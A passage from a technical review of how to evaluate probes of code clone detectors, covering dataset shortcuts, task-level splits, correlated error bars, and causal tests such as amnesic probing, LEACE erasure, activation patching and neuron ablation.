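The high precision means little, because about 97% of the labelled pairs in the full dataset are clone pairs. The fall in recall is hard to interpret, because most of the clone labels are wrong under the strict definition, so some of the pairs CodeBERT rejected may not be true clones.

Kitsios and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They selected 23 tasks from BigCloneBench, with 100 clone pairs and 100 non-clone pairs for each. They trained detectors on 22 tasks, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for every task. They also trained on BigCloneBench and tested on SemanticCloneBench, where a clone pair consists of two answers to the same question on the programming site Stack Overflow, and then did the reverse. The table shows F1 scores in percent, with accuracy in brackets:

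| Detector | Familiar tasks | One task held out | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 (82.3) | 65.7 (49.8) | 63.2 (50.9) |
| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 (70.8) | 65.2 (48.7) | 42.7 (51.0) |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 (56.0) | 63.8 (51.0) | 49.8 (52.1) |

F1 drops by 31 points on average. Kitsios and colleagues report a largest drop of 48 points, although ASTNN's F1 falls by 51, from 93.8 to 42.7. Accuracy is more informative than F1 here, because always answering "clone" gives an F1 score of 66.7% on balanced data. The detectors' accuracy was at chance when they moved from one dataset to the other. CodeBERT's results are especially relevant to probing because Kitsios and colleagues trained only its last layer.

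The figures for familiar tasks come from earlier papers, which used other subsets of BigCloneBench. To check whether the choice of subset caused the drop, Kitsios and colleagues retrained the three detectors on their own 23 tasks with the usual random split, and all three scored above 92%. But holding out a task also removes its exemplar functions from training. If the detectors had learned to recognise exemplars, some of the drop would come from losing that shortcut, and running the one-program baseline with both kinds of split would show how much.

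The detectors also transferred poorly when trained on POJ-104 instead of BigCloneBench, with accuracies of 50% to 66% on SemanticCloneBench. Pinku, Mondal and Roy (2024) likewise report in *On the Use of Deep Learning Models for Semantic Clone Detection* that three detectors with high F1 scores on BigCloneBench performed very differently on SemanticCloneBench, with variations sometimes above 20%.

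Kitsios and colleagues also tested three large language models by showing them one clone pair and one non-clone pair before each question. F1 scores were only two to five points lower when these examples came from a different task, but even with examples from the same task, the scores were just 63% to 70%.

The remedy is to split the data by task, with all programs for a task on the same side of the split. But if the detector was trained on the test tasks, its embeddings may already group those programs by task, and the probe can use those groups. A strict test needs three separate sets of tasks: one to train the detector, one to train the probe and one to test the probe.

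### Shared names, constants and layout

Programs for the same task often use the same identifier names. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul describe a 2022 experiment in which a linear model given only these names did about as well on BigCloneBench as ASTNN and two other detectors. When the experimenters replaced the names with abstract ones, the three detectors' F1 scores fell by 16% to 27%. BigCloneBench's makers found methods by searching for terms such as `FileUtils.copyFile`, which makes it easier for models to rely on names.

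Contest programs also reflect their authors' habits. Puri and colleagues noticed that some C++ contestants paste the same constants and data structures into every solution, often without using them. This makes solutions to different problems look alike. Indentation and line breaks can also reveal an author, but running every program through an automatic formatter removes those differences.

Experiments by Xu and colleagues show which surface features affect clone detectors most. They rewrote the second program in each test pair and left the training data unchanged. Where the programs could run, they compiled and ran samples of the rewritten versions and found no change in behaviour. Each of their 29 evaluations tested one conventional detector on one dataset. Reordering code, such as by swapping two independent statements, changed the F1 score by less than one point in 27 evaluations, while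 changing names and constants lowered it in all 29. On POJ-104, rewriting constants, such as replacing `5` with `(2+3)`, reduced performance more than rewriting loops, conditionals or any other single kind of element.

Detectors with nearly equal scores on the original programs could differ greatly after the programs were rewritten. On the original POJ-104 programs, CodeBERT scored 99.7% and xASTNN, a variant of ASTNN, scored 99.3%. When Xu and colleagues applied all their rewrites together, CodeBERT fell to 52.9% and xASTNN to 90.4%.

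A model can also fail completely with only a small drop in F1. After the rewrites, ASTNN's F1 on BigCloneBench fell only from 95.9% to 88.6%, but the model labeled 98.6% of the non-clone pairs as clones. About 80% of the test pairs were clones, so always answering "clone" would have given about the same F1.

The same rewrites can test a probe. The researcher trains it on embeddings of the original programs, then tests it on embeddings of rewritten test programs. If accuracy falls, the researcher trains a new probe on embeddings of rewritten programs. If the new probe does well, the embeddings still contain the information, but in a form that the first probe could not use. If it also fails, the rewrites may have removed information that the probe relied on, such as shared names.

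Renaming every identifier to a neutral name such as `v1` or `v2`, in both the probe's training and test programs, removes the most obvious shortcut, which is matching names. It also makes the code unlike what most models were trained on, which could lower accuracy even if the probe wasn't relying on names.

### Near-copies on both sides of the split

If one program is in the training data and a near-copy is in the test data, a probe can reuse what it memorised. Puri and colleagues screened CodeNet for near-copies with a method from *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018). The method calculates the Jaccard similarity of two programs, which is the number of distinct tokens they share divided by the number that occur in either. Puri and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9, and a second threshold of 0.8 for a version that counts repeated tokens.

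This screen catches pasted code but not renamed code. The function `total` from the first section and its renamed copy `add_up` each contain 16 distinct tokens and share 12, so their similarity is 12/20 = 0.6. The screen would treat them as unrelated, although one is a type 2 clone of the other. Renaming all identifiers before calculating the similarity would fix this.

In a study of clones, it is better to keep each group of near-copies on the same side of the split than to delete every near-copy, because clones of types 1 and 2 are near-copies by definition. Splitting by task keeps most of these groups together, but it can separate near-copies when a dataset lists the same task twice, as POJ-104 does with problems 26 and 62.

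### Thousands of pairs from a hundred programs

A set of 100 programs yields 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, but it contains only 100 independent samples. If the model represents one program badly, that can cause errors in all 99 pairs that include it. Error bars calculated as if every pair were independent are therefore too narrow.

Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on these pairs. The usual formula gives a standard error of

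$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{4950}} \approx 0.0057,$$

or about 0.6 points. With 100 independent observations instead, it would be $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$, or 4 points, which is seven times as large.

The correct value depends on how strongly errors on overlapping pairs are related. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the probe's results on two pairs that share a program. With $n$ programs, each pair overlaps with $2(n-2)$ others, so for accuracy $a$ on all $N$ pairs the standard error is

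$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}\bigl(1 + 2(n-2)\rho\bigr)}.$$

For the example above, this gives:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Equivalent number of independent pairs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,950 | 0.6 points | 79–81% |
| 0.05 | 458 | 1.9 points | 76–84% |
| 0.25 | 99 | 4.0 points | 72–88% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.05 more than triples the standard error. A three-point difference between two layers of a model could therefore easily be noise, even if it looks decisive with a confidence interval that ignores the correlation. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul left out significance tests on pairs in their embedding experiment for this reason.

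One solution is to resample programs instead of pairs. The researcher draws 100 programs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the accuracy on pairs of different programs from that draw. The spread over a thousand draws gives a more realistic error bar. To predict how a probe will do on new tasks, the researcher should resample whole tasks, because programs for the same task also resemble each other. Kitsios and colleagues similarly treated their 23 held-out tasks as 23 observations.

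The largest clone datasets are small when measured by distinct methods or tasks instead of pairs. The CodeXGLUE version of BigCloneBench has 1.7 million pairs but only 9,126 methods. The full dataset covers 43 tasks, and eight of them account for more than 90% of its clone pairs.

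## Does the model use what the probe finds?

With clean data and the right baselines, a probe can show that a detector's embeddings encode a property, but not that the detector uses it. The probe learns its own weights, and the detector may not use that information. Researchers test whether the detector uses a property by changing the embedding and checking whether the output changes.

### Encoded but unused

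Suppose each embedding has two entries, and the second is 1 for programs with a loop and 0 for all others. To compare two programs, the detector subtracts one embedding from the other and uses only the first entry of the result. A probe for loops would always be right, yet setting the second entry to zero in every embedding would not change any of the detector's verdicts.

Networks can end up with such information because training rewards them for keeping what helps and often does not penalise them for keeping the rest. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Like many clone detectors, these networks encode the two inputs separately and then compare the vectors. The researchers trained one network only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not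 help it choose an answer. They trained another on the same number of ordinary pairs and probed both for tense. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. For one architecture, the probes reached these accuracies, in percent, with chance at 50%:

| Property | Ordinary training pairs | Property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.93 | 82.79 |
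| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 |

The networks encoded each property almost equally well whether or not it could help with the task. The parser that selected the pairs made some mistakes, so the pairs probably included a few sentences in other tenses. But if the networks had encoded tense because the task required it, accuracy should still have fallen noticeably.

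Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When networks trained on the full dataset started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Networks can also encode noise. In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to tell whether two strings began with the same letter, `a` or `b`, and inserted the letter `c` at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the `c` well above chance, although it had nothing to do with the task. Smaller networks encoded it less clearly but did the task equally well.

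A researcher could use the same design for clones by training one detector only on programs that contain loops and another on the same number of programs, some with loops and some without. The researcher would then probe both detectors for loops. If the probes were equally accurate, their success would not be evidence that detecting clones requires information about loops.

### Removing a property step by step

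To find out what a trained model uses, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from its embeddings and measured how its behaviour changed. Their method starts with a linear probe, which learns a weight vector $w$ for the property. The probe's score depends only on how far an embedding $h$ extends in the direction of $w$, so the researcher subtracts that part:

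$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

Afterwards $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every input, and the probe gives the same answer for all of them. For example, let $w = (1, 1)$ and $h = (3, 1)$. Then $w \cdot h = 4$ and $w \cdot w = 2$, so $h' = (3, 1) - 2\,(1, 1) = (1, -1)$. What this does to the model depends on the weights of its output layer:

| Output weights | Score before removal | Score after removal |
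|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$ | 2 | 2 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 3 | 1 |

The first output layer is orthogonal to $w$, so removing the $w$ direction has no effect on it. The second relies partly on that direction.

A new probe may find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure until a new linear probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. When a property has several labels, the probe has one weight vector per label, and each round removes that many directions. The researchers then passed the altered embeddings to the rest of the model.

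Any change to an embedding can harm a model, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. As a further check, they gave the model back the correct labels for the removed property and fine-tuned its output layer. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

They applied this to BERT's final embeddings and measured how often it predicted the right word. BERT could see the word in question, which explains the high starting accuracy. The results, in percent except for the number of directions, were:

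| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.50 | 585 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
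| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that BERT encodes but does not use at this point. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing the information slightly improves word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, they found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removal, though with so few properties only a strong correlation would be detectable.

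The result for dependency labels is much weaker than the fall from 94% to 7% suggests, because BERT's embeddings have only 768 entries and removing 738 random directions caused almost as large a fall.

### When removal takes too much

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) argues that a probe can learn the wrong direction. Suppose the first entry of an embedding records what a program computes and the second records whether it has a loop. The ideal probe for loops has the weights (0, 1). But if programs with loops also tend to have higher first entries, the probe may learn (1, 2).

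For example, two programs might have the embeddings (1, 3) and (1, −3). Removing the direction (1, 2) turns them into (−0.4, 0.2) and (2, −1). A detector that uses only the first entry gives both programs a score of 1 before the removal, and scores of −0.4 and 2 after it. A researcher would wrongly conclude from this change that the detector uses information about loops.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the second entry alone predicts the property perfectly. They prove it for classifiers that maximise the margin between classes, assuming that the first entry also separates the examples closest to the boundary.

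They also tested the problem on real text, using classifiers that could not have learned to use a property because it had the same value in all their training data. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the property was whether a sentence contained negation words. Removing information about negation should not have affected this classifier, but its accuracy eventually fell to the level of random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. They recommend trying any removal method on a model known not to use the property.

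### Exact linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023) avoids the trained probe. It proves that a linear classifier cannot achieve a lower average error than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average embedding. This holds for cross-entropy and every other convex measure of error. To erase information about loops, it is therefore enough to make the average embedding of programs with loops equal to that of programs without them. The smallest change that does this is

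$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all embeddings. The matrix $W$ rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that are correlated with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. A yes-or-no property costs only one direction. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for the iterative method that Elazar and colleagues used.

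Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with both methods. Word accuracy before removal was again 94.12%. Afterwards it was, in percent:

| Property | Iterative removal | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
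| Dependency label | 8.74 | 4.67 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.60 | 4.86 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 72.95 | 90.21 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

With the iterative method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, but with LEACE, targeted removal did more damage for all three. The results support the original claim that BERT uses these properties, but the drop for dependency labels is now about seven points instead of 87.

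LEACE changes the embeddings so little that researchers can apply it at every layer. Using it to remove part-of-speech information from all layers of the language model LLaMA-7B raised the model's average prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left the error at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the measured importance of a property depends heavily on how researchers remove it.

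### What erasure can miss

LEACE only partly answers Kumar and colleagues. If programs with loops are usually longer, their average embedding also differs in the parts that encode length. Making the averages equal then removes some information about length, and a detector that relies on length will change its verdicts. Researchers can reduce this problem by calculating the averages from programs of similar length with and without loops.

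Non-linear traces can also survive. In the earlier example, each program has a single entry, 0 or 1, and two programs are clones if their entries match. The concatenated embeddings of clone pairs and non-clone pairs have the same average, (½, ½), so LEACE would change nothing, even though a small non-linear network could separate the two groups perfectly. Many detectors have non-linear layers after the embedding, so an unchanged verdict does not prove that the detector ignores a property. *LEACE* conjectures that it is generally infeasible to block every non-linear classifier without destroying other information.

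Even a linear score can remain informative after erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that groups with equal average scores may still differ in how their members rank. Suppose four programs with loops score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four without loops all score 0. Both groups average 0, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies seven of the eight programs correctly. A researcher should therefore check the AUC after erasure as well as the accuracy of a newly trained probe.

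*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares several methods by how thoroughly they change a property and how little else they affect. It finds a trade-off between the two, and no method was reliable at every layer. Methods that remove the property were far less reliable than counterfactual methods, which give it a different value. For example, a counterfactual method would change the embedding of a program with a loop to resemble that of a program without one.

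### Transplanting activations between equivalent programs

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal vector from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second output changes accordingly. The model produced the copied vector itself, whereas erasure can create embeddings unlike any the model normally produces.

Chen and colleagues used this method on code, so their study does intervene on the model. They had found that a probe could often read a program's result several layers before the model's own remaining layers could decode it. To learn what happens in between, they gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B pairs of equivalent programs, one with a `for` loop and the other with every step written out. In 107 pairs where each step updated two variables, the late layers gave the correct answer a higher score for the loop version.

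They then copied the outputs of the feed-forward parts of layers 25 and 26 from the run with a loop into the matching run without one. In the 69 pairs where the correct answer's score differed enough between the two runs, this closed 82.6% of the gap. It also corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying from a random program closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected none, so most of the effect depended on using the matching program.

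This is good evidence that the late feed-forward layers help turn information about the result into an answer, at least in this model and for programs of this kind. However, the model had to predict a program's output and never had to judge whether two programs were clones.

In other cases, the model computed a usable answer and then lost it. When Chen and colleagues copied the earlier hidden state into a later layer of the same run, the model recovered the correct answer in 47.8% of these cases. A wrong output therefore doesn't prove that the model never had the information in a usable form.

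### Which neurons does a code model need?

Yin and colleagues also intervened on a model, setting chosen neurons to zero while it wrote code. They compared two ways of finding neurons specific to a programming language. The first, LAPE, uses activation statistics to look for neurons that are active mostly for one language. The second, their own, multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that activation would affect the model's prediction error.

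Without any removal, Llama-3.1-8B solved 46.34% of the Python tasks in at least one of three attempts. The relative changes after removal were:

| Neurons removed | Number | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python neurons chosen by activation statistics | 2,752 | −7.7% | −36.4% |
| Python neurons chosen by activation and gradient | 4,656 | −82.9% | −77.6% |
| Random neurons | 4,656 | −18.4% | −8.9% |

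A neuron can thus be active mainly on Python code without being important for writing Python. But 7.7% and 82.9% are not directly comparable, because the second method removed many more neurons. Random removal is a fairer comparison, and the 82.9% drop is still far larger than the drop it caused. Neurons with large gradients are also expected to matter, because the gradient directly measures a neuron's influence on predictions.

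These neurons are not specific to Python either, since removing them reduced performance on JavaScript almost as much. The result for Go is more convincing. Removing 315 neurons cut performance on Go by 87.7% and on Python by 3.9%, while removing 315 random neurons cut performance on Go by 5.3%.

Yin and colleagues did not intervene in their clone detection experiment, so the good results from layer 9 of Llama do not show that the model relies on that layer when asked whether two programs are equivalent.

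### Types and security flaws

Gorgone and Carcassi did not intervene on the models they probed for data types. They acknowledge that linear probes cannot prove that the types play a causal role when the models write code, and suggest activation patching as a next step.

One of their results does suggest that a model can encode information without using it. In each example, the model has to choose between two functions, only one of which accepts the given argument. For Python without type annotations, probes on CodeLlama identified the argument's type about 96% of the time but the correct function only about 62% of the time, with chance at 50%. The model may encode the argument's type without combining it with what each function accepts. It may also encode the choice of function non-linearly, in which case a linear probe could miss it. Only an intervention could show whether the model uses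 the argument's type to choose the function.

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) compared probes with the answers of the same models, again without intervening. Wiryadi trained a linear probe for each of five models on Python functions with security flaws and their corrected versions. The test used 147 real flaws of types absent from the training data. The probes ranked the flawed function above its correction in 61% to 67% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. When the models had to write "yes" or "no", they gave the same answer for both functions in 72% to 97% of cases.

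Part of this difference comes from the form of the answer. A written verdict can only be yes or no, while a probe's score can reflect a slight difference between two functions. When Wiryadi instead compared the probabilities the models gave to "yes" after reasoning step by step, the models ranked the pair correctly in 45% to 58% of cases. The probes still did better on all five models, but the difference was statistically significant for only one.

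The probes had also been trained on labelled pairs. Security fixes often add a check, which makes the function longer, so a baseline given only the length of each function would help show how much of the signal concerns security. A researcher could test whether the models use this signal by erasing the probe's direction and seeing whether the probability of "yes" changes.

### Changing the code a clone detector reads

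The closest causal evidence on clone detectors comes from changing their input. In a study of four models, experts examined 280 pairs of Java methods, marked the parts of the code that made the methods similar or different, and distinguished essential parts from incidental ones. The researchers then deleted marked code and checked whether each model's classification changed as human judgement would predict. For example, if a model classifies two methods as clones because of their shared core, deleting that core from one method should change the classification.

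The models were CodeBERT, CodeT5, GPT-3.5-Turbo and a graph-based clone detector. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the least accurate of the four but matched the experts' reasons most closely, so accuracy alone did not show which models relied on the right code.

This experiment changes the code rather than the embedding. It can show that a verdict depends on certain lines, but not which property of those lines matters. Deleting a loop, for example, also removes its variable names and shortens the program. Changing the embedding could, in principle, remove only the information about the loop.

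### What a removal experiment on a clone detector would measure

No published study appears to have removed a property from a clone detector's embeddings and measured the effect on its verdicts. The experiment would be simplest for a detector that encodes the two programs separately. To test whether such a detector uses loops, a researcher would calculate the LEACE formula from a set of training programs and apply it to both embeddings before the comparison. If the detector subtracts one embedding from the other, the constant parts of the formula cancel:

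$$r(u) - r(v) = (I - W^{+} P\, W)(u - v),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The researcher would first confirm that new probes, including a small non-linear one, can no longer find loops in the altered embeddings. The next step is to run the detector's original comparison component on them and record how the estimated probability of a clone changes for each pair.

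Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of that change, because the detector could become more accurate after losing information it used. Suppose a difference in loops lowers the detector's estimate of the probability that two functions are clones. Erasing the loop information should then raise the probability for `total` and `credit`, which are clones even though only `total` has a loop. It should hardly affect the probability for `total` and its renamed copy `add_up`, which both have a loop. The researcher should therefore report results separately for pairs that differ in loops and pairs that do not.

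Several comparisons would make the result easier to trust:

- **Random directions:** removing the same number of random directions, over many draws, shows how much any change of this size disturbs the detector.
- **A detector that cannot use loops:** if erasing loops also changes the verdicts of a detector trained only on programs with loops, the method is removing something else.
- **A property that matters:** renaming experiments have shown that some detectors depend on identifier names, so erasing information about names should change their verdicts. If it does not, the method is too weak.

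The same approach could test DeepCodeProbe's claim that funcGNN relies on the edges of the control flow graph, which the probe's accuracy could not establish. But erasing the clone label from $u - v$ would be uninformative, because if the comparison component is a single linear layer, LEACE guarantees that that layer can do no better than a constant guess, whatever the detector had learned.

A detector that reads both programs together needs a different procedure. If the researcher erases information about loops at one layer, later layers may recompute it from the remaining information about the tokens. The researcher would have to erase it from every token, at that layer and each later one, as in the LLaMA experiment.

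The researcher could also retrain the comparison component on the altered embeddings. If accuracy falls with the original component but recovers after retraining, the detector was using information about loops but did not need it to detect clones.
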